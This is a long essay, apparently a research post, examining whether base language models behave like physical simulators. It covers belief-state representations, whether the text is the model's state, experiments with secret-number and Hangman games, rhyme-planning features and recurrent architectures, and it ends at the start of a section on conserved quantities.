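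The philosopher David Lewis suggested that the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever description of the world best combines simplicity with information. Some regularities of text combine the two well. Copying works for any name, and several experiments suggest that the examples in a text influence a model more than the text's description of them. Gupta and colleagues found this with biased coins. Bigelow and colleagues gave one version of GPT-3.5 prompts that repeated a short pattern of heads and tails. After enough repetitions, the model switched from random-looking flips to continuing the pattern almost perfectly, whether the prompt attributed the flips to a weighted coin or to a non-random algorithm.

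The jump between 49% and 50% tails also does badly by the same standard. Documents that mention a 50% coin may differ from those that mention a 49% coin, but this explanation would need evidence from a collection of such documents, and it would still add a special case to the law.

The reversal curse is harder for a defender of the analogy to explain away. If a real document contains the words "Ivo Brandt is the keeper of the lighthouse at", the next word will almost always be "Skarn", because people who write such sentences generally know where he works. A model that gives another name has therefore mispredicted the text as well as getting the fact wrong.

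## Rules about meaning, inferred from evidence

The fundamental laws of physics are few and short, and they relate quantities such as mass, charge and distance. A description of how a base model continues text needs terms that don't appear in those laws, such as "joke", "promise" and "villain". For example, sonnets tend to stop after fourteen lines, witnesses under cross-examination tend to be evasive, and "The capital of Australia is" tends to continue with "Canberra".

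metasemi compared two scenes that GPT can continue equally well. In one, Harry Potter casts the spell Expelliarmus. In the other, an engineer uses classical mechanics to build a suspension bridge. In the wizard's story, a wand flies out of someone's hand although nothing has touched it. In the engineer's story, a bridge that loses a cable has to sag. The same parameters produce both scenes, so the physics in a rollout depends on the kind of text. metasemi concluded that we shouldn't expect the model's rule to turn into real physics as models improve. A better model would be better at spells too.

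Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, argues that even the name "language model" is misleading, because these systems model texts. "New York" is more common in writing than "Dayton, Ohio" largely because more people live there, not because it is more grammatical. A linguist would try to separate the facts about English from the facts about cities, but training on prediction doesn't require this, because both affect which token comes next.

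Stories add regularities of their own. If a novel describes a loaded pistol on page 10, someone will probably fire it before the end, whereas a real pistol kept in a drawer usually stays there. Milička writes that some simulated characters assume the world follows clichés and typical plots, and recommends the subject to literary scholars as an unexplored field. He gives no measurements of the effect's strength.

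The model's rule doesn't refer to meaning either, if we take the rule to be the transformer's equations. These describe how to multiply and add numbers, and they fit on a page or two. But a network with random parameters follows the same equations and produces gibberish, so everything that distinguishes a competent sonnet from gibberish is in the model's very large set of parameters.

### A large rule and a small state

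metasemi also noted that quantum mechanics applies a fairly simple rule to a vast state, while a language model does the reverse. We can estimate by how much. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits. Its context window holds 128,000 tokens from a vocabulary of about 131,000, so it takes 17 bits to specify each token. These figures are typical of large open-weight models from 2025. The rule then takes up 4 × 10¹¹ × 16 = 6.4 × 10¹² bits, and the state takes up at most 128,000 × 17, or about 2.2 × 10⁶ bits.

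For comparison, a litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. In classical mechanics, each molecule needs three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. At 16 bits per number, describing all the molecules takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ bits. Newton's laws and a simple formula for the force between two molecules would fit in a short paragraph, or roughly 10,000 bits. The rule for the Game of Life takes only 18 bits, one for each combination of a live or dead cell with zero to eight live neighbours.

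| System | Rule (bits) | State (bits) | Rule divided by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells | 18 | 1,000,000 | 0.000018 |
| Litre of air | about 10,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | about 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Language model | 6.4 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10⁶ | about 3,000,000 |

Storing each parameter in 4 bits divides the last ratio by four, and a context window of a million tokens lowers it to about 380,000. Neither change brings it close to the ratios in the other two rows. Quantum mechanics would make the contrast with physics even greater, because a general state of just 300 two-state particles requires 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

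The Standard Model of particle physics has about two dozen constants that nobody can derive from its equations, such as the mass of the electron. One could compare a language model's parameters to these constants, but a language model has far more of them.

The ratio helps to explain why janus's parable of the exam doesn't fully apply to GPT, where some of the knowledge has to be stored in the network. Suppose a prompt of 20 tokens asks for the atomic masses of the first 100 elements, to four digits each. The prompt contains at most 340 bits, and the answer has 400 digits, or about 1,300 bits. The random numbers that the loop uses to draw tokens contain no information about atoms. If the answer is right, most of it must have come from the parameters.

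The prompt still matters, because it affects whether the masses appear. A story can introduce a character with the word "chemist", which takes about 17 bits. That is far too few to describe a chemist's brain, but enough for the model to use what its parameters contain about chemistry. In physics, two people who differ in what they know must also differ physically in some detailed way. In a rollout, the difference can be a single word, because the rule contains the details.

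### The prompt as evidence

At the end of "Simulators", janus included a table that compares GPT with other systems that one might call simulators. Two of its columns are about training, so they don't really apply to physics. These are some of the entries in the other four:

| | Generates rollouts | Rule is distinct from what it simulates | Stochastic | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | Yes | Yes | No | No |
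| Physics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SimCity, a city-building game | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human imagination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apart from training, the only difference janus marked between GPT and physics is in the last column, which records whether a system is evidential, meaning that it treats its input as partial evidence for an uncertain prediction. Physics instead carries its input forward mechanically. Where a falling cup goes next depends on its position, velocity and the forces on it, regardless of who dropped it.

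With text, where the words came from often does matter. If someone writes in a letter that they are waiting for a telegram, the next page probably won't mention a smartphone. This is because the telegram is evidence of when the person wrote the letter, not because it prevents anyone from owning a smartphone. The date affects whether either is likely to be mentioned. It is a latent variable, a fact that shaped the text but needn't appear in it.

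ryan_greenblatt gave an example with a document that begins "NEW YORK—After John McCain was seen bartending at a seedy nightclub". McCain was a US senator and a former presidential candidate, so this is an unlikely news story but a plausible joke. After sampling a few continuations from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, ryan_greenblatt estimated that it was about 90% sure the text came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper.

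Bayes's rule shows how a reader could reach such a figure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the words about McCain, 97% of documents that open with "NEW YORK—" are ordinary news, 2% are celebrity gossip and 1% are satire. A gossip column is 20 times as likely as ordinary news to contain those words, and a satirical paper is 1,200 times as likely. Multiplying each starting probability by the relative likelihood gives 0.97, 0.40 and 12, and dividing each by their total of 13.37 gives the new probabilities.

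| Source | Before the words | Relative likelihood of the words | After the words | Probability that "sources" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news | 97% | 1 | 7% | 5% |
| Gossip | 2% | 20 | 3% | 10% |
| Satire | 1% | 1,200 | 90% | 40% |

The best prediction for the next token is the average of the predictions for the three kinds of source, weighted by their new probabilities. The probability of "sources" is 0.07 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40, or about 37%. If "sources" does come next, the probability of satire rises to 98%. The calculation is the same when the loop has drawn the word at random, even though no newspaper wrote it and it may never become clear from the text who did.

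ryan_greenblatt took this as a reason to avoid the word "simulation". The model's prediction doesn't match any single version of events, since it averages over many possible publications and authors. Even when the text has made clear that it is from *The Onion*, the author and the date can remain uncertain. One reader replied that they had always understood a simulator as something that simulates a whole distribution of worlds, which narrows as the prompt supplies more information. ryan_greenblatt agreed that this was what janus meant, but he thought it was not what people usually mean by a simulation.

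Weather services run simulations in a way that resembles the reader's description. Because their measurements of the atmosphere are incomplete, they start the same program from dozens of slightly different states and compare the forecasts. They use one procedure to estimate the present state and another to move each estimate forward in time. The laws of physics correspond only to the second procedure. A base model does both with a single function, so in this respect it is more like a forecaster with incomplete data than like the atmosphere.

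### Tracking hidden causes inside the network

ryan_greenblatt's estimate of 90% came from the text that the model produced. A network might produce a suitable mixture of continuations even if nothing inside it corresponded to the probability of satire. To look for such a quantity, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on data whose hidden causes they had chosen themselves.

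The data came from hidden Markov models. Each model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move, and an observer sees only the tokens. The observer's "belief state" lists the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. The term is standard in this field and doesn't imply that a network believes anything.

One of their examples repeats a cycle of three digits: a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which part of the cycle comes next, so each has a probability of 1/3. The first digit they read has a 1/3 chance of being the fixed 1 and a 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 chance of being a random digit that is also a 1. If they read a 1, it is therefore twice as likely to be the fixed one, so there is a 2/3 chance that the random digit comes next and a 1/3 chance that the cycle starts again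 with a 0.

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In general, if η is the current belief state and the observer sees token x, the new belief state is:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

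Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one particular hidden state to another. The **1** in the denominator is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A program that generates these digits only has to store its place in the cycle, but one that predicts them has to work out that place from the digits, even if it already contains the rule for the cycle. Shai and colleagues stress that this makes prediction more complicated than generation. Nothing in physics corresponds to this extra work, because the universe doesn't have to infer its own state.

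The table also shows why a predictor should keep more information than it needs to predict the next token. In three of the rows, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the odds for the digit after that differ. That second digit is certain to be 0 after "0, 1", but has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 after "1, 0". A network that stored only the odds for the next digit couldn't distinguish these cases, so its predictions would be worse one step later.

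In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is then a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. They fitted a linear formula to turn the 64 numbers of the network's final internal activity into a position in the triangle, and the resulting points formed the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the same procedure put every point near the centre.

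Another process produced two random digits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. It had 36 belief states, many with identical odds for the next token. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the states themselves (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between their next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network's representations therefore preserved distinctions that mattered only for later tokens, though these were spread over several layers.

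These processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues note that they found the results of Bayesian updating but didn't test whether the network performs the updates. For ordinary language, a complete list of hidden states would be far too long for any network to represent in this way, so a language model would need to compress it somehow.

Later work suggests one kind. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), several hidden processes determined the tokens together, and the network kept a separate belief state for each. With 1,000 possible authors, 200 publications and 50 genres, separate storage requires only 1,250 probabilities, rather than one for each of 10 million combinations. The separate lists are enough only if author, publication and genre are independent, but real authors tend to stick to certain genres. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026)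 extended the idea to agents that respond to each other, which is closer to a conversation between two characters. It proves that under certain conditions the beliefs about the two sides stay independent if they start that way, and reports separate representations in transformers trained on such data.

The data in all these experiments looked nothing like English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used a more realistic setting. Jerpelea had Google's Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents while he pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions, chosen to be hard to notice in the text. The active direction was the hidden state. It lasted about 20 tokens on average, then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone, with no information about the directions.

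An ideal observer with full access to the original model could identify the active direction 76% of the time. A linear formula applied to the new network's activity identified it 58% of the time, versus 12.5% for random guessing, and matched the ideal observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49. Each token gave only weak evidence for a direction, which Jerpelea estimates at 0.05 to 0.1 nats, enough to multiply the odds by about 1.05 to 1.1. Over 20 tokens, the odds change by a factor of about 3 to 7, so the network must have combined clues from many tokens.

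Much of this success came from recognizing the directions themselves. A second network learned from documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. When Jerpelea tested it on the ring documents, it still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. The first network's advantage disappeared in the part of each document before the first change, where knowing the ring doesn't help. We would expect this if the first network also used the rules of the hidden process, but the effect is modest.

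For a large model trained on ordinary text, the evidence is thinner, because nobody has a list of the true hidden causes. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of internal features that might together represent a distribution over three or more alternatives, and found 13 candidates. If a group represents such a distribution, its full set of proportions should predict the next token better than any single feature. Five of the 13 passed this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

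Levinson also tested whether changing a group's activity changed the text in the expected way. He tested only groups whose meaning an evaluating model could recognize to some extent, which left out four of the five. The remaining one scored higher than any other group and seemed to distinguish third-, first- and second-person writing, although the evaluating model could hardly recognize the second-person examples. But random groups also scored well on this test, and one beat every real candidate tested except that one. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. They concern broad features of style and grammar, and no one has yet found a network's running estimate that a story about John McCain comes from *The Onion*.

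### Near and far

In physics, what happens at a place depends directly only on its immediate surroundings, a principle called locality. The Game of Life has a strict version of it. Each cell depends on its eight neighbours, so a change takes at least 100 steps to affect a cell 100 squares away. In the real world, no influence travels faster than light.

A transformer has no such limit within its context. In a mechanism called attention, the network gives each earlier token a score for its relevance to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from the tokens according to those weights. The weight of a token with score s is:

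weight = eˢ / (sum of e raised to each token's score)

If one token has a score of 12 and 50,000 others have a score of 0, the token with the higher score still gets 76% of the weight, whether it is the most recent or the most distant. Networks can learn to give distant tokens lower scores, and some restrict certain layers to nearby tokens to save computation. But a detective's discovery on page 200 can depend directly on a name from page 1, even if the pages between contain no trace of the name.

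Newton's law of gravitation was an excellent law even though it wasn't local either, since it had every body pull on every other instantly. But gravity weakens with distance in a fixed way. If two bodies move 10,000 times farther apart, the pull between them becomes 100 million times weaker, whatever the bodies are. In attention, the strength of a connection depends mainly on what the tokens are and what they mean in context.

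This matters for anyone who wants to study the rule piece by piece. As janus noted in a footnote, locality lets people simulate small parts of the world without simulating all of it. An engineer can test a model bridge in a wind tunnel and ignore the next town. But a paragraph taken from the middle of a document may behave quite differently without the document's first line, especially if that line was "Every statement below is false".

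### Comparison with biology and economics

A defender of the analogy can reply that biology and economics also have laws, and that these mention particular kinds of things and hold only under certain conditions. For example, mammals give birth to live young, except for the platypus and the echidnas, and people buy less of a product when its price rises, except when a high price is part of its appeal. "Objects fall, except where a wizard intervenes" would be a legitimate law by the same standard.

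The reply is a good answer to the complaint that rules about meaning can't be laws. It also fits how people study base models, by trying many prompts and classifying the results, much as a naturalist would.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that the laws of higher-level sciences have exceptions, which can often be explained at a lower level. If a drug fails in one patient, a doctor may find the reason in the chemistry of an enzyme, and the laws behind that chemistry are shorter and more general than anything in medicine. A base model's regularities rest instead on its 400 billion parameters, which are far more complicated than any regularity people have found in its output. The transformer's equations are simple, but they are the same whatever the network has learned, so they can't explain why a coin described as 50% fair behaves differently in the model's output from one described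 as 49%.

Such a quirk more likely comes from the training text, or from how training generalized from it. Biology and economics are therefore better comparisons for the regularities in a rollout, but they lack features that made the comparison with physics attractive. janus's exam parable relies on a law that applies to every student and contains no facts about chemistry. Biology's generalizations don't apply to everything, and they contain many facts about particular organisms, much as a model's parameters contain many facts about chemistry, wizards and bridges.

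## State held only in tokens

Whether a language model's internal activity can contain facts that the text doesn't depends on what counts as a state. Halfway through a detective story, one might expect the activity to contain the murderer's name, because the context takes up only a few million bits and the network computes far more numbers than that while it reads.

In physics, the state of a system is the information about its present needed to calculate the probabilities of its possible futures. A pendulum's state consists of its position and its momentum, which is mass times velocity. A photograph shows only the position, and a pendulum photographed at its lowest point could be hanging still or swinging in either direction. Once both position and momentum are known, the pendulum's earlier motion adds nothing to a prediction of its future. This is called the Markov property.

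A second photograph of a pendulum, taken a moment before the first, can replace the momentum, because the change in position gives the velocity. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the pendulum's motion, but no fixed number of earlier tokens is enough to predict text, because a detective's discovery on page 200 can depend on a name from page 1.

### What one step passes to the next

When a transformer reads a token, each layer computes lists of numbers that the attention mechanism uses when the network reads later tokens. Programs that run language models usually keep these lists in memory to avoid recomputing them. In a model with 126 layers, each storing 16 lists of 128 numbers per token at 16 bits per number, the lists for one token take up about 4.1 million bits, compared with 17 bits for the token itself.

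In a standard transformer, the lists for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the program deletes the whole store and runs the text through the network again, it gets practically the same numbers back. The lists save time, but the 4.1 million bits that each step passes to the next add no information to the text.

The token the loop drew is the only thing a step adds that nobody could have calculated beforehand. It adds at most 17 bits, and usually fewer. When the loop drew "boil" with a probability of 0.25, the draw added log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

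A user can therefore stop a rollout mid-sentence, save the text, and resume a year later on another computer with the same network and sampling settings. Every continuation will have the same probability as if the rollout had never stopped. A single photograph of a pendulum, by contrast, is not enough to restart it correctly, because the photograph doesn't show the pendulum's velocity.

### Is the text a state in the physicist's sense?

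In 2023, Steiner suggested treating the text itself as the state and the model as a set of learned rules for how that state evolves. ryan_greenblatt replied that this was fine but not very interesting, because any random process has the Markov property if the state includes its whole history.

A pack of cards shows why this is a serious objection. The chance that the next card is an ace depends on every card dealt so far, but we can calculate it from just the number of cards left and the number of aces among them. Calling the full list of dealt cards the state would also make the process Markov, by definition, but the two numbers are a much more useful state. Momentum is useful for the same reason, since it replaces an endless record of past positions, whereas calling the whole text the state replaces nothing.

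Steiner mostly agreed and attributed any interesting structure to the training text. He also conceded that simulacra don't exist purely in the text, so anyone who talks about them also relies on things a reader infers from the words. The belief states that Shai and colleagues found in small transformers are one kind of shorter summary, but nobody has such a summary for ordinary English.

Another reader pointed out that the state is technically only the last 4,000 tokens, or however many fit in the context window. This makes the number of possible states finite, but even GPT-2's much smaller window allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴. Outside repetitive loops, a rollout will almost never repeat a state, so the reader agreed that the correction doesn't make the structure more interesting.

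If the only mention of a character's name drops out of the context window, the model can't recover the name except from traces in the later text. Some programs drop old tokens but keep the stored lists for the tokens that followed. Those lists still depend on the dropped tokens, so the text in the window is no longer the complete state.

Jan K's note on "semiotic physics" calls the single latest token the state. He defended this choice with a comparison to systems whose next position depends on their last two positions. He wrote that he would still call the current position the state, and say that the dynamics also depend on the direction from which the system entered it. For a pendulum, this amounts to calling the position the state and leaving the momentum in the history. Physicists include momentum in the state so that they don't need the history. For text, the "direction" would have to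 include every earlier token in the window.

One of Jan K's readers, a mathematician, raised five objections to his choice. A token is too small to describe a situation, just as a pixel is too small to describe a frame of film. The amount of text needed also varies. In a record of coin flips, the last digit gives the coin's current position, but in the digits of pi, a 1 could be at any of the many places where a 1 occurs. Many texts also don't describe one situation that changes over time. Novels have flashbacks, and the second half of a non-fiction book may be gloomier because its author lost a job partway through writing it.

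These three objections are good reasons to prefer the whole text to the single token. The other two also apply to the whole text, because they concern facts nobody has written down. A storyteller may imagine a princess in a blue dress but never mention the colour. The words are at best a rendering of what the storyteller has in mind, as a photograph is of a moving pendulum. The reader's last point was that a model doesn't represent one complete scene either, only a set of possible scenes that shrinks as the text grows.

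Suppose a base model, asked to continue "The colour of her dress was", gives "blue" a probability of 40%, "white" 25% and "red" 10%, with the rest spread over other words (the numbers are invented). The storyteller had already imagined the princess in blue before anyone asked. If the text is the opening of a printed book, a later chapter may also say what colour the dress is, perhaps green. A rollout has no later chapter and no imagined scene beyond what the network can compute from the words. Here the network computes only a probability for each colour, so the dress has no definite colour until the loop draws a token.

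The reader doubted the simulator framing mainly because of a further case, in which a user interrupts the story and calls the dress red. This is awkward for a storyteller who had imagined it blue. But if the text is the state, the model had not chosen a color and has no earlier choice to give up. The user has changed the state, as someone might push a pendulum, and the model continues from there.

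### Thinking of a number

A guessing game can test the point about the princess's dress. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) imagines a person playing twenty questions with a chatbot. The chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers yes or no to each question. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. This couldn't happen if the object had been fixed at the start. The paper presents this as an argument and doesn't report how often the object changes.

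We can make the argument exact with a smaller game, in which a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 4. Suppose the model perfectly predicts people who choose each number equally often. The user asks whether the number is 3, and the model answers "yes" with probability ¼. If it answers "no", the other three numbers each have probability ⅓, so when the user asks about 1, the model says "yes" with probability ⅓. This happens in ¾ × ⅓ = ¼ of all games. The same calculation gives ¼ for 2 and for 4.

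These are also the odds for a person who chose a number before the first question, so nobody can tell the two players apart from a single game. The difference can be detected only if someone can copy the conversation. Suppose the user makes two copies after the first "no" and asks for the number in both. A person who had chosen a number would name it both times, but the model draws a new answer in each copy, and the two answers match only a third of the time.

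*Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom version of the game, compares this behaviour to a story the physicist John Wheeler liked to tell. In Wheeler's "surprise version" of twenty questions, the players agree beforehand not to choose an object. They may answer as they like, as long as each can think of an object that fits all the answers so far. Wheeler used the story to illustrate his view of quantum measurement, in which the result doesn't exist until someone asks for it.

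A model can still fix a number if its tokens determine one. If it put all its probability on 7 after a particular prompt, every copy would give 7, but so would every game that began with that prompt. To vary the number from game to game, the model has to store the result of a random draw in its text. Shanahan and colleagues mention that it could write its choice in a monologue hidden from the user, or put it in the visible conversation in encoded form. For example, the secret number could be the number of words in the model's first reply.

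Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tried a version of the game on 17 models. Each conversation began with a request to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, followed by a ready-made reply in which the model said that it had done so. The experimenters then asked whether the number was 1. In fresh copies of the conversation they asked whether it was 2, and so on up to 10, with 200 trials for each number. If a player has chosen a number and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1:

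P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05 because they answered no to almost every number. Three models came within about 0.2 of the right total, namely Llama 3.1 8B (0.98), Llama 3.1 405B (1.195) and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085). Huang and colleagues then changed the range of numbers and found that GPT-4o's good result was a coincidence.

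| Numbers to choose from | Sum of GPT-4o's probabilities of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2.18 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.6 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.92 |
| 1 to 9 | 2.025 |
| 1 to 10 | 1.085 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.08 |
| 1 to 40 | 0.005 |

A total far from 1 rules out an honest player with a fixed number, but a total of 1 doesn't show that the model has fixed one. In the game with four numbers, the perfect predictor also gives ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 without choosing anything. The test therefore measures how accurate a model's odds are, and a model whose only state is its text could pass it. Most of these models failed because they said "no" too often.

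Huang and colleagues also had two models play a longer game, in which the model thinks of an object and answers up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini always contradicted itself, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o answered all 250 without contradicting itself in 13.5% of 200 games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored object, which means the model has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones. This is only part of the explanation, because GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when they told it at every step which object it was thinking of and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on.

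The third test was a number trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, repeat them to make eight, move some around, set one aside and discard the others until one remains. The remaining number always equals the one set aside. Models that answered immediately gave matching numbers in at most 26% of trials, and usually in far fewer. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, succeeded in all 150 trials, and o3-mini in 145. Such a model can wait until the last question to choose four numbers, then write them down and work through all the moves. Its success fits the claim that the state is in the tokens, although a model could also pass by guessing how the trick works and naming any number twice.

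However, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that standard chat programs discard the hidden reasoning tokens after each turn. A model may choose "jazz" as its secret word while it reasons, reply that it is ready, and have no record of the word when the first guess arrives. They observed such failures in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To measure the effect, they had four open models host games of Hangman and copied each conversation after four turns. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, using five candidates that all fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the other four. Without its past reasoning, each model passed in 2% to 12% of 50 games. This is close to the 8% (0.2 × 0.8⁴) expected from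 a player that has no word and says "yes" to each candidate independently with a probability of one in five. When the program kept all earlier reasoning in the context, the same models passed in 82% to 98% of games.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a player whose replies depend only on the visible conversation can't reliably answer consistently with a secret while the conversation leaves more than one possibility open. The proof considers two words that both fit the conversation so far but require different answers to the next guess. The player has the same odds of giving each answer whichever word is the secret, so it can't be right for both. This result applies if someone chose the word beforehand. A player can still always give answers that fit some word, as in Wheeler's game, so a careful model could host a single game without a noticeable error.

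### Plans inside the network

Poetry seems to be a counterexample. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model's line ended in "rabbit". The researchers found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green", the model wrote a different line that ended in "green". Across 25 other poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

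The network thus represented the word "rabbit" several steps before it appeared in the text. But it computed the features at the line break from only the tokens up to that point. If the stored activity were deleted and the same text run again, the same features would become active, and later steps could use them as before. The text determines the plan, much as the current positions and motions of the Sun, Earth and Moon determine an eclipse in 50 years. Refuting the claim that the text is the state would require two ordinary runs with the same tokens but different plans.

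The experiment creates such a pair. While the researchers add the feature for "green", the network's activity no longer follows from the text, and someone with only the text would predict the wrong probabilities. The difference disappears once a program recomputes everything from the tokens. A plan can't contain a hidden random choice either. The network's activity may already favour 7 when it generates the claim that it has thought of a number, but it favours 7 in the same way in every copy of the conversation.

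Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning more strictly in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The model must represent a future word, and that representation must both cause the model to write the word and shape the words that lead up to it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but this doesn't count as planning because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

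A better example is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must produce "a" or "an" before the profession. The 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 usually chose "an" when the coming word required it, while the two smallest versions always chose "a". Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" in the larger model, and it chose "an" less reliably when they turned these off. Such a plan can still change. If the loop draws the less likely "a", "accountant" no longer fits and a word such as "bookkeeper" becomes more likely, because the next step starts from the text as it is.

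In couplets, the Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom composed the line to lead to it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared larger models from three families by copying a model's activity at the line break of one poem into a run on another poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the second lines then took the first poem's rhyme. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the swap had almost no effect, although a simple formula could extract information about the coming rhyme from their activity at the line break. These two models retrieved the rhyme from the last word of the first line each time they used it. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the figure for Gemma is imprecise (95% range 48% to 78%).

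Smaller models seem not to use a plan at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, replaced all the activity at the line break in every layer of open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the activity alone. He thinks this limits where Anthropic's result applies but doesn't refute it, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably much larger.

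Whether a model attends back to the rhyme word or retrieves a stored plan, the tokens determine what information it can use. Gemma computes part of the answer at the line break and reuses it, while the other models do this computation later. The difference matters for detecting a plan early.

### Systems that carry more than tokens

The claim depends on how standard transformers work, and other designs can break it to different degrees. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers of fixed size, which it updates at each step:

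hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the latest token, hₜ is the new list and f is the trained network. The program can throw away each token after the network has read it. This saves memory, because after 100,000 tokens the stored lists of the transformer described above would take up about 50 gigabytes, while h would not have grown.

Such a network is more like a pendulum than a transformer is, because its past affects its future only through a state of fixed size. The Markov property is therefore a real restriction, not just a result of counting the whole history as the state. The last few thousand tokens may not determine h, because h can retain information from much older ones. But the complete text does determine it, since running every token through the network again from the beginning gives the same h.

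Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks might do better at their games. Such networks might track a long series of answers more reliably, but recurrence alone wouldn't let a model pick a random number in secret, because two copies that have read the same text have the same hidden state h. In 2025, recurrent layers also entered widely available language models, usually alongside attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and IBM's Granite 4.0, released that autumn, combine the two, so they carry forward both a fixed-size state and a store that grows with the text.

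A model can also be trained to reason without choosing tokens. In 2024, researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego trained GPT-2 to feed its final internal vector back in as the next input for several steps before writing an answer. The vector has 768 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can carry about 12,000 bits, while a GPT-2 token carries at most 16. During these steps, the state is in the vectors rather than the tokens, so a reader of the transcript can't follow the reasoning.

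Even so, the steps contain no random draws, so anyone with the network and the question can repeat them and get the same vectors. The text would stop determining the state only if the designers added randomness to the vectors. A model could then choose a secret number in them. Reasoning in vectors was still mainly a research topic in 2025, and the hidden reasoning in the commercial models that Baldelli and colleagues describe consists of tokens.

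Memory outside the conversation is much more common. Baldelli and colleagues gave their Hangman hosts a private note, usually under 100 tokens, which the model rewrote after every turn and the program added to the next prompt. The pass rate rose to 76–100%, about as high as with all the past reasoning. Four existing memory systems scored 0–14% because they store and look up facts from the conversation, where the secret word had never appeared.

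Even with a private note, Qwen3 32B passed only 18% of the time in a second task, where it played a patient with a secret illness for a medical student to diagnose. The note is also just more text to the network, but with it the visible conversation is no longer the whole state, so a user who saves the chat and continues it elsewhere may get a patient with a different disease.

Tools go further because they connect the text to information that no prompt contains. If a model looks up a share price, the same context can lead to different continuations on Monday and Tuesday. The network's rule hasn't changed, but the state of the whole system now includes the stock exchange. A model with the right tools can also play the guessing game as a person would. It can run a program that picks a random number and saves it to a file without displaying it, then run another to check each guess. The number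 is fixed from the first question, even though it isn't in the model's text and nobody could compute it from the network.

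## Why text generation has no conserved quantities

If friction is negligible, a roller-coaster car that starts from rest 20 metres up reaches the bottom at about 20 metres per second, whatever the shape of the track. We can calculate this speed without tracing the car's path because its total energy is the same at the bottom as at the top. Energy is a conserved quantity, a function of the system's state that keeps the same value along every path the system can take.

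A conserved quantity for text would be a function that assigns each context a number that stays the same however the sampling loop continues the text. Comparing its values on page 1 and page 200 could reveal that a rollout had gone wrong in between, and its initial value could rule out certain endings in advance. There is a short proof that no useful function of this kind exists under ordinary sampling.

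### Noether's theorem

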